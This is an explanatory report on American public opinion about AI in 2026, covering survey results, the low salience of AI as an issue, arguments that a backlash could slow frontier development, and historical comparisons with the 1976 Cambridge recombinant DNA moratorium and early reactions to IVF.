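# Whether public hostility to AI could shape how societies respond to AI discoveries and the pace of change

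## What does the public think of AI, and where could that opinion matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing, reading medical scans or proving theorems. Its use has spread quickly through offices, schools and homes since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Americans have grown warier of it over the same period. Some politicians, companies and campaigners now treat that wariness as something that could slow AI's development or change its direction. How much effect it could have depends on what people feel about AI, how much they care, and whether they act.

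Anti-AI sentiment means the negative attitudes to AI that surveys measure, whether or not people act on them. A backlash begins when people act on those attitudes by protesting, refusing to use a product, voting on the issue, suing, or demanding a law. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take.

In March 2026, negative sentiment toward AI was widespread, but its salience was close to nil. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reported for NBC News that 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. Only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular among the topics in that poll. In the same month, the polling company Gallup (2026) asked a random sample of adults to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. Less than half a percent of answers fell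 under "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category it had. Two months later, a crowd at a graduation ceremony booed Gloria Caulfield, a Florida property executive, for calling AI the next Industrial Revolution, an episode that opens Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. This was mild backlash from a very small part of the public, but it went further than telling a pollster that AI is too risky.

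Psychologists and political scientists have long made a similar distinction. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates what people think about a thing from how they feel about it and how they act towards it, and warns against inferring action from opinion. In a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023, it found that the vast majority measured only what people think. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what people think of AI and much less about whether they would act on it.

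### Four points at which opinion could act

The public has the least influence over frontier development, the building of AI systems more capable than any that exist. A small number of companies decide what to train and when. Ordinary people can influence them only indirectly, through investors, employees and governments, or by opposing the data centres that house the computers AI runs on.

Opinion could also affect how people receive AI-driven discoveries, meaning scientific, medical or mathematical results to which an AI system made an essential contribution. Doctors, patients, journal editors, drug regulators and other scientists decide whether to accept these results. General dislike of AI does not reliably predict their decisions, since someone who resents chatbots may still take a medicine that an AI system helped to design. Dreksler and colleagues found that support for AI varies widely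 with the task and the field of use.

The largest number of people have a direct say in diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use after its invention. Employers choose whether to buy AI tools, teachers whether to allow them, and customers whether to tolerate them. But many of these choices are constrained. For example, workers may have to use a system their employer has adopted, whatever they think of it.

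Salience matters most in lawmaking. A legislator gains little by acting on a majority opinion that doesn't change anyone's vote, and may benefit from siding with a minority that cares intensely. Law can also affect the other three points, because a statute can restrict the training of new systems, the approval of a medical device or the use of AI in hiring.

Most general survey questions fit one of these points better than the rest. A question about how people feel about AI "in daily life" is closest to diffusion, while one about whether AI is developing too fast is closer to frontier development. A hostile answer to either may be only weak evidence of how the respondent would receive a new cancer drug.

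### The surveys of 2026

The most careful comparison of recent American polls is Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published in November by the research site Our World in Data. Roser included only surveys with a probability sample, in which pollsters pick people at random instead of letting them volunteer. The five that qualified came from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling institute; Gallup with Bentley University; Quinnipiac University; the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania; and the company Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post*.

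| Survey | Dates in 2026 | US adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397, by telephone | 55% expect more harm, 34% more good |
| Gallup–Bentley | 4–11 May | 3,270, online panel | 9% positive, with a middle answer on offer |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488, online panel | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally, 9% more excited |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320, online panel | More negative than positive |
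| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545, online panel | 57% bad for society, 42% good |

All five point the same way. In a January 2025 review of a far wider range of polls, including British ones, Dreksler and colleagues called the evidence mixed on whether people were more positive or negative about AI. The difference may be due partly to a change in opinion and partly to which polls were included.

The size of the gap between negative and positive views depends heavily on which answers a survey offers. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. In the Ipsos survey, 99% chose one side or the other. The negative share differs by only five points between the two surveys, but the positive share is 9% in Pew's and 42% in Ipsos's. If both questions measured the same attitude, most of Pew's middle group would lean towards "good" once they had to choose. The questions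 are not quite equivalent, since Pew asked about a feeling and Ipsos asked about a judgement, more than three months later. Even so, it is risky to quote Pew's ratio of more than five negative answers to each positive one as the balance of American opinion. Both surveys put the negative share at somewhat more than half, but the size of the favourable group remains uncertain.

Strong opinions are more lopsided than opinion overall. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 17% in the Ipsos survey answered "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". People with strong views are the most likely to join a backlash, so this imbalance may matter more than the overall split.

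Wording has an even larger effect on questions about catastrophe. When Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser adds these together and concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. In the Ipsos survey a few weeks later, which worded the question differently, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Both results can be true, because people may worry about an outcome they think unlikely. Far more people in the Ipsos survey saw a "high risk" of more everyday dangers: 73% for AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs and 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions. In the same survey, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

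How pollsters find respondents can also distort results. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, often in return for small rewards. Pollsters can weight the panel to get the right proportions of each sex and age group, but they cannot correct for whatever made people join, or for those who click through without reading. In an example Roser gives from outside AI, 20% of Americans under 30 in one opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a random sample.

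Errors in polls about AI are probably smaller than that, though they are hard to isolate. In May 2026 an Economist/YouGov poll, which draws on an opt-in panel, found that more than 70% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, including 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans, Axios reported. In late September AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked a random sample of 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. The share saying too quickly was 76% among Democrats, almost the same as in the YouGov poll, but 54% among Republicans, 14 points lower. The four months between the polls may explain some of that difference.

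The AP-NORC finding is the closest a general survey comes to measuring public opinion on frontier development, and it is clear because respondents could have chosen "about the right pace". It does not amount to a demand to stop. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but Democrats and Republicans also gave similar weight to promoting innovation. In Quinnipiac's September poll of 1,202 adults, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Respondents did not have to give anything up to say so, and such support tends to weaken when a policy requires sacrifices.

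### How opinion has moved since 2021

Pew has the longest comparable series of American polls on AI. Since November 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021. That rose to 50% by June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The 2021 figure is slightly less comparable with the others because the first version of the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and came with a short definition, which later versions dropped.

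Nearly all of the rise in concern from 37% to 52% came early. Pew had already recorded 52% in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and the total has barely moved since. Opinion among young adults has changed much more. They used to be the most enthusiastic group, and in 2021 a quarter of those under 30 were more excited than concerned. That share is now about one in ten, and Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 55% of under-30s are more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group. In the Ipsos survey, the young were the most hostile group, with 65% of under-30s calling AI bad for society compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

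Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, as TechSpot reported. Workers are less pessimistic about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry technology could make their job obsolete, though that is up seven points from a year earlier.

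The Ipsos survey shows the same gap between how people think AI affects society and how they think it affects them. While 57% called AI bad for society, 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good for them. So some of the hostility comes from people who think they benefit from AI, and they seem less likely than others to stop using it themselves. One-off polls are weak evidence on whether using AI changes people's opinion of it.

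### Party and age no longer divide people as they did

Concern about AI used to be more common on the right. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were nearly equal, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, the share was 56% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans.

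The partisan divide is wider when the question is about society. In the Ipsos survey, 63% of Democrats and 58% of independents called AI bad for society, while 51% of Republicans called it good and 47% bad. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar divergence in the Axios Harris Poll, which ranks companies by reputation. Republicans and Democrats held roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost nothing favourable to say about them.

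The newspaper links this change to a new administration that promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. That explanation is plausible, because partisans often judge a policy by who is behind it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports a reversal in trust in regulation that is consistent with it. In February 2026, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the federal government could regulate AI effectively. If party loyalty is the cause, a change of president could reverse the pattern again, and hostility to AI would be less settled than a stable national total implies.

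Neither party has a clear advantage on AI so far. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Pew found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI. This gives politicians an opening, since many voters have an opinion on AI but don't favor either party on the issue.

### Experts and other countries

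AI experts are much more positive about AI than the public is. In surveys carried out in 2024 and published in April 2025, Pew compared the American public with about 1,000 US-based AI experts, mostly authors and speakers at AI conferences. Pew found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. It also found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public.

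There is some evidence that the public would view AI more favorably if it knew more. Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but they can also be more worried about particular risks and uses. The experts in Pew's sample also differ from the public in ways other than knowledge. Many earn their living from AI, and people who expect good things of a field are more likely to enter it. The gap between experts and the public helps explain why several executives at leading AI companies told Axios they were surprised by the negative polls.

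Americans also view AI more negatively than people in many other countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, and Faverio and Kikuchi note that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed that year, including South Korea, at 16%. Pew did not poll in China, where the usual source is an annual Ipsos survey reprinted in Stanford University's annual AI Index. In the 2024 round, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Across all the countries in the series, the favourable share rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Axios.

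The Chinese figure should be discounted somewhat, because Ipsos interviews people online and cautions that its respondents in China and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Roser's rule about random samples would exclude the survey. Still, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 44 points, and Dreksler and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. The strongest AI developers outside the United States are in China, so hostility among Americans could slow American companies without much effect on the pace of work elsewhere.

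### How much people care

At the end of 2025, few Americans named AI as a top national problem. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a brief on the public's priorities for the coming year, pollsters asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems for the government to work on. Immigration, the economy, health care and the cost of living were all in the top ten, but AI was not. Gallup's monthly question about the most important problem had similar results through July 2026. "Advancement of computers/technology" reached 1% in April and rounded to zero in the other six months, while 28% of people in July named the government or poor leadership. Similarly, only 6% of the senior congressional staff who answered a survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

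By October, polls ahead of the congressional elections showed much larger numbers. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, taken on 8–12 October, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. More counted the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

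The two polls asked different kinds of question, so they don't show a leap from nothing to a third of the electorate. In December people had to think of AI for themselves, with room for five answers. In October respondents could evidently endorse many issues at once, since the shares add up to far more than 100%, and people say yes to a listed item much more readily than they bring it up unasked. AI is very rarely the first thing on an American's mind, but about a third of adults will give it weight when somebody raises it. Other polls from that month give AI a similar rank. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' top priorities. In the same Gallup survey, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran.

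Data centres are the one AI issue that may matter more politically than its low salience suggests. Quinnipiac found in September that 72% of adults would oppose an AI data centre in their own community and 21% would support one. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study of 3,917 registered voters, found that 61% disliked it when elected officials backed data centres in their area, while 8% liked it. Even among Republicans, 44% disliked it and 14% liked it. For most voters, this will not outweigh the price of food or petrol. But an official who supports a local data centre will probably please few voters, and the small number who vote on the issue could matter in a close race.

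## Why might a backlash be useful before AI's benefits have spread?

People who fight a data centre usually want to keep it out of their own town. Some writers on AI think opposition of this kind could do more. It could win time to make AI safer or to bring it under public control, and the chance to win that time may not last. None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but together their versions rest on five premises:

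1. AI's harms and risks arrive before its benefits reach most people.
2. A technology is easier to change early than late.
3. Hostile opinion can delay AI or redirect it.
4. People will use the extra time well.
5. Opposition will weaken once many people benefit, so the opportunity is temporary.

Evidence can bear on each of these, but two also depend on values. Whether harms come before benefits depends partly on how one weighs a lost job, or a small risk of catastrophe, against a faster diagnosis. Whether people use time well depends on what they ought to do with it. The rest concern how technologies, institutions and publics behave.

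The argument depends most on people using the extra time well. A delay does lasting good only if somebody uses it to test the system, write rules or prepare the people it will affect. If opposition delays a powerful new system by a year, but companies, regulators and researchers do only what they would have done anyway, the same system will arrive with the same faults. The world will have gone an extra year without its dangers or its benefits, and little else will have changed.

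Opponents have a reason to act early because opposition to AI is predicted to weaken once people benefit from it. If people stayed hostile, opponents could wait for better evidence, unless the technology had become too hard to change by then.

### The dilemma of control

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control", which scholars now usually call the Collingridge dilemma. At first, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, society and the economy often depend on it too heavily to change it easily. When a city's residents discover what car exhaust does to their lungs, for example, the city has already built suburbs that they can reach only by car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes much of the later difficulty to groups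 that have formed around the technology and have an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge's dilemma only partly supports the case for an early backlash, because it implies that change is easier early on but that early critics can't know which changes to ask for. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse or correct later, not a halt to new technologies until societies could predict the results. He also looked at what makes a mature technology inflexible, including its scale, the time it takes to build and competition between its makers. On this view, a backlash that made hospitals keep staff who can work without an AI system might do more good than one that delayed the system by six months. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, revisits his work with present-day questions about who is accountable for innovation and how the public should take part in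 it.

It is also unclear whether AI is still at an early stage. Chatbots are already in ordinary use, and many companies have reorganised work around them. But frontier development is still at the stage when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control and its effects were least understood. Opponents can therefore be too late to keep chatbots out of schools but early enough to affect the systems that come next.

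In *Controversies as Informal Technology Assessment* (1986), Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, offered a partial answer to the problem of early ignorance. Formal technology assessment asks experts to work out a technology's likely effects. Rip argued that public controversies also help reveal these effects, without anybody planning it. Opponents look for risks that developers have little reason to look for, developers run studies in response, and claims that withstand criticism from both sides become more trustworthy. This learning can stop if the two sides become too attached to their positions to consider new evidence. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, by Schot and Rip, discusses a more deliberate approach, developed mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark, which brings new participants into discussion with developers early enough to affect the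 design.

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist, compared resistance to new technology with acute pain in *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), a book he edited on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology. Acute pain draws attention to a part of the body, makes a person stop, and prompts them to do something differently. Bauer thought resistance could do the same for a society or company introducing a technology, by showing that something needed correcting. But pain is often a poor guide to its cause. A pain in the arm can come from the heart, and anger about a data centre can come from high rents or a dislike of billionaires.

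### How unpopularity could slow companies down

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on an online forum where people discuss AI risk, describes three ways public opinion might slow unsafe development. It starts from the premise that many people dislike AI but very few consider it a top issue, which matches the polls of early 2026.

The essay calls its first mechanism a "cultural permission structure", meaning that people with influence find it easier to use their influence when they expect the public to approve. Its main example is the campaign against the trusts, the business combinations that dominated American industries such as oil around 1900. Journalists attacked the trusts because readers who already resented them would buy the papers. The articles increased their resentment of the trusts, which helped President Theodore Roosevelt to act against them. The essay similarly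 argues that the whistleblowers Edward Snowden and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, acted on their own convictions, but that the public mood gave them reason to think people would listen.

Its example from AI is weaker. The essay credits the community on its own forum with helping people like Leopold Aschenbrenner feel able to leave OpenAI. But OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, and the approval of one online community is weak evidence of the effect of public opinion.

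Corporate lip-service is the second mechanism. Companies say what the public wants to hear, and the essay suggests that they find it hard to keep saying one thing while doing another. The oil company BP rebranded itself "Beyond Petroleum", and ExxonMobil published climate risk reports in 2018 after years of pressure from investors. The essay accepts that such statements can calm the public without changing much, but argues that the alternative was no change at all, and that activists, investors and regulators can hold a company to what it has said. BP's later record suggests that they can't always do so, since in 2025 it cut its planned spending on renewable energy and raised its spending on oil and gas.

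The essay focuses mostly on friction, meaning the delay, cost or legal risk that opposition adds to a project without banning it. A city council can refuse a permit, and a state attorney general can open an investigation that is popular with voters. Even when a bill fails, companies learn that the next one might pass, so they may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations. Local governments can also act without waiting for Congress, as San Francisco and Boston did when they banned their own agencies from using facial recognition.

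According to the essay, public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, which gives caution an advantage. One of the essay's examples shows how that advantage could later pass to AI's supporters. Donald Trump failed to repeal the health-care law known as Obamacare in his first term, partly because of public opposition. The law had been unpopular for much of the time since Congress passed it in 2010, but by 2017 about 20 million people had gained insurance and more Americans wanted to keep the law. If people tend to protect what they already have, public opinion will slow AI while it is new and may protect it once people rely on it. This is the best reason in the essay for thinking that the opportunity is temporary, although the essay doesn't draw that conclusion.

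The essay's practical advice is to draw public attention to job loss, surveillance and automated decisions, which most people find easier to picture than human extinction. It expresses the hope that friction over everyday harms will also reduce the larger risks, but doesn't argue for this in full. It also leaves open which messages would do more good than harm, and so whether people would use any time gained well.

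### Stigma and the case for pausing early

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, expected public hostility to have a much larger effect. In 2023 he predicted that moral stigma could delay artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work, for longer than regulation could. He thought that people would come to see building AI as shameful, as they do some other lines of work. Researchers used to prestige would be badly prepared for this, and could move to well-paid jobs elsewhere in computing. Investors and suppliers would keep away to protect their reputations. Legislators would also find it easier to ban work that the public already condemned. He cited chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s as precedents.

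Miller expected the stigma to grow out of job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence committed with its help. He thought unemployed lawyers, accountants and programmers would be unusually effective opponents, because they have the education and often the savings to organise. He presented all this as a forecast and did not at first say whether such a backlash would be good, though he said he would probably argue later that it could be.

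His comparisons leave out money. Few people stood to profit from cloning humans, while many companies already earn money from AI, and a researcher shunned by some people can still be very well paid. Stigma may also do harm. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* warns that encouraging hostility could lead to conflict and then to catastrophe, but concedes that it is hard to judge whether the benefits of open argument outweigh that danger. People who feel like outcasts may also be less willing to report problems to the critics who shunned them.

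In 2026 Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued for pausing AI as soon as possible. She was answering people who favour a pause but want to wait until the last safe moment, so that the most advanced AI possible can help with safety research during it. They also worry that the public will tolerate only one short pause, and that pausing too early will look foolish. Grace replied that nobody can stop a whole industry at a precise moment, or be sure when that moment has come. A first pause would also put in place the means to carry out a second. She thought that many people dislike AI but feel powerless because they believe nobody can stop technological progress. If they saw a government do it, they might demand more.

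The Covid-19 lockdowns cast some doubt on the idea that one halt makes the next one easier. Governments learned how to impose lockdowns in 2020, but many people came to resent them, so a government might find it harder to impose them again. A pause in frontier AI development would disrupt daily life much less than lockdowns did, so it might cause less resentment. Whether it made a later pause easier would probably depend on whether people thought the first had been worthwhile, and therefore on how well the time had been used.

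*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) gives further reasons to think that delay makes a halt harder. "Human level" here means AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such systems would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard against a halt. AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up the building of stronger AI, probably by more, because progress in capability is easier to measure. And if one person with a good model could do work that once needed a team of specialists, a government would struggle to find everyone breaking the rules. These are versions of the Collingridge dilemma, with the added difficulty that the technology could help people evade control.

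Dickens also gives a reason waiting might help. If AI takes people's jobs, they may dislike it much more, and their anger could outweigh the economic pressure to continue. This challenges the prediction that opposition will weaken as AI spreads. AI could improve medicine and make many goods cheaper while ending some people's careers, and the people who lose most are likely to be the most politically active.

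*AI populism's warning shots* gives another reason to doubt that benefits will calm people down. It defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold this view believe that billionaires are pushing AI on an unwilling public to cut jobs and watch the population. They don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether driverless taxis are somewhat safer. Usefulness might win over people who worry that AI doesn't work or isn't safe, as it has with some earlier technologies, but it would do much less for people who object to who owns AI.

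### Time for democratic institutions

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard University, is mainly concerned with ownership. In her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026), she describes a transfer of political power to technology corporations and denies that any of it was inevitable. In a radio interview, NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she calls the result "government by machine instead of government by consent". Grace and Dickens want a delay to allow time to make dangerous systems safe, while for Lepore its purpose is to let citizens decide how far machines and their owners should govern at all.

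Lepore thinks the fights over data centres have begun to serve that purpose. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she says she can hear "the screaming of the brakes" in the 2026 primary elections, because voters of all parties have turned against officials who supported data centres. She values the fights because they have produced real democratic deliberation. *Dr. Jill Lepore* (Park, 2026) summarises a podcast interview in which Lepore also described the backlash as giving democratic institutions time to catch up.

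Park also attributes to Lepore the broader historical claim that technologies which meet early resistance tend to fit into society more safely than those that spread without oversight. This is plausible but hard to test. People may resist some technologies because their dangers are easy to see, and visible dangers are also easier to regulate. The comparison also leaves out technologies that resistance stopped entirely, including any that would have fit in badly.

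Lepore also overstates how hostile people are. She told NPR that more than 70% of Americans oppose data centres and don't think AI will bring anything good to their lives. Quinnipiac's September poll roughly supports that figure for opposition to data centres, but it is far too high for the claim about people's lives, since half of the people in the Ipsos survey thought AI was good for them personally.

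Lepore wants more than opposition. In the NSPR interview, she calls for people to sit down in a room together, with better information, and decide. One American city did nearly that with a new technology fifty years ago.

### Cambridge, 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then wrote guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 for the least risky work to P4 for the most dangerous.

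Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in an existing biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several of its own scientists objected, including the biologist Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, and a local newspaper reported the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had feuded with Harvard for years. He called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. On 7 July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work in the city, and later extended it. Experiments at the two lower levels continued.

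The city also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of residents who did not work on recombinant DNA. They included a physician, a structural engineer, a nun and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar who later wrote a history of the controversy. The board met through the autumn, questioned scientists on both sides, and held a mock trial in which supporters and opponents argued their cases. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the P3 research go ahead, with more safeguards than the NIH required.

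The council passed an ordinance on 7 February, seven months after the halt began. The NIH could impose its guidelines only on research it funded, but the ordinance applied them to everyone in Cambridge. It also required safety training, tests of bacteria for antibiotic resistance, and community members on safety committees. It banned P4 experiments in the city.

The feared disease never appeared. Later experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than many scientists had thought, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. Cambridge adopted rules for commercial laboratories in 1981, and the biotechnology company Biogen opened there soon afterwards. The city became one of the world's largest centres of the industry. Clear rules may have helped, because companies knew what the city required, but the nearby universities would probably have attracted them anyway. The halt also delayed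 Harvard researchers who were competing with rivals in California to copy the insulin gene.

The case is good evidence that people can use a delay well. After an angry hearing, the council adopted enforceable rules that both the city and its scientists could accept. The case does not support the premise that harms arrive before benefits, since the feared harm never came. Benefits did not calm the opposition either, because Cambridge had already settled its rules for universities and companies when American regulators approved the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, in October 1982. The review and falling estimates of the danger seem to have done more to settle the dispute.

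### What Cambridge had that AI may lack

The review board only had to decide whether the city should allow one grade of experiment in its laboratories, and on what conditions. AI is a broader subject that includes hiring software, chatbots for children, weapons and systems that nobody has built yet. A board could review any one of these, but a single halt and review could not settle how to handle all of them.

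Cambridge also had authority over the buildings where the work would take place. A town that rejects a data centre cannot control what the company trains in the next county or in another country. The Cambridge halt did not stop recombinant DNA research elsewhere, but this mattered little because the city was mainly trying to protect its residents from an accident in a local laboratory. People who fear a catastrophe from frontier AI need a halt that works everywhere. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* considers a pause or slowdown relatively likely but says it is unclear what China would do.

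The board also had existing safety rules to improve on, which scientists had spent two years working out. Frontier AI developers have not agreed on a comparable standard. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist. A review board for AI would therefore have to help create such standards before it could decide whether a company met them, and seven months might not be enough.

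Money and secrecy also make the comparison harder. In 1976 nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA, and the researchers worked at universities where they expected to publish their results. The board could call them in and question them. AI companies treat much of what they know as a trade secret, and a halt of several months could cost them a great deal of revenue, so they have much more reason to fight a review than Harvard had. They also have much more money to spend on fighting it.

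### Is early opposition uninformed?

Many people who work on AI safety dismiss popular opinion as uninformed or misdirected, according to *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*. This is partly true, since few people could explain how a language model works, and much online criticism of AI is about art or calls the technology mostly hype. Someone who believes AI can't do much has little reason to support rules for very capable systems.

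But early in a technology's life, everybody is uninformed about the effects that matter most, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. Developers know far more than the public about how their AI systems work, but they can't say with much confidence how those systems will affect employment or elections. People who know a lot about AI also worry about the pace of development. Pachocki, whose remarks Sloan reports, is one of the people in charge of building it, and Sloan sees a consensus forming in the industry that a slowdown is needed.

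In Cambridge, the opposition combined expert knowledge with local anger. Hubbard and Wald understood the biology, and Vellucci contributed mainly his resentment and his vote on the council. The two scientists and Vellucci would not have achieved much without each other. The residents on the board started out knowing little about recombinant DNA, but after questioning experts for several months they could write rules that worked. Many of the original fears turned out to be exaggerated, and the board allowed the research to go ahead.

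Ignorance does more damage when people choose a remedy. People don't need to understand neural networks to ask for an independent check before a company releases a powerful system, but they do need technical knowledge to decide what the check should measure, which systems need one and when a halt should end. An angry public that demands all of this at once may get a rule that is easy to announce but does little to reduce the danger.

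## How did attitudes to earlier technologies change once people had lived with them?

The case for an early backlash includes a prediction that people will object less to AI once they benefit from it. Optimists about AI often make the same prediction and find it reassuring. Rikki Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, appeals to history and argues that technology makes lives better. Attitudes to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the car, vaccination and the internet all changed, but only IVF fits the prediction well, and people still disagree about part of the procedure more than forty years after it was introduced.

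### In vitro fertilisation

In IVF, a doctor takes an egg from a woman's ovary, fertilises it in a laboratory and transfers the embryo to her womb. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England on 25 July 1978. The public is usually said to have found the idea repellent until her birth. *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of the same name, gives the figures behind this account. In a 1969 poll, more than half of American adults thought IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were against God's will. After the birth, 60% thought IVF should be available to anyone who wanted it.

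These figures exaggerate the change. The 1969 result covered three practices together, including one in which another woman carries the child. The 60% evidently comes from a Gallup poll of 4–7 August 1978, printed in an appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). Gallup described a doctor using a wife's egg and her husband's sperm, and asked people whether they opposed this as "not natural" or favoured it because it let a couple have a child they otherwise could not. Sixty per cent were in favour and 27% opposed.

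Far fewer people wanted IVF to be open to everyone. Louis Harris and Associates polled 1,501 American women in the same week and found that 85% would allow IVF for married couples who could not conceive, but only 21% would allow it for unmarried couples living together and 11% for lesbians or gay men.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* rejects the claim that the public was hostile to IVF at first and later accepted it. It argues that the first reaction was fascination and approval, and it objects to commentators using the claim to predict that people will get used to cloning and "designer babies". This account is right about August 1978, but a poll taken after the birth can't show what people thought before it. Opinion probably improved when Louise Brown turned out to be healthy, though nobody can say by how much without an earlier poll that asked the same question.

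Louise Brown's health mattered because doctors had disagreed about whether IVF could produce a normal baby, as Kiefer recalls in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*. In the Harris poll, 63% of women wanted to prohibit the procedure until further tests had settled its effect on birth defects. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, doctors ran more than 60 tests on the child in her first days. Her parents had sold their story to a newspaper group, which would pay the full sum only if she had no serious abnormality. Unlike most technologies, IVF could show in a single case both the benefit that supporters had promised and evidence against the harm that many people feared.

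Support for IVF continued to grow. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that in repeated Australian polls, support for IVF to help infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. In the United States, 82% called IVF morally acceptable in May 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. Some of the American rise may have come from younger generations replacing older ones rather than from people changing their minds, since 71% of adults under 30 favoured IVF in 1978, compared with 47% of those aged 50 and over.

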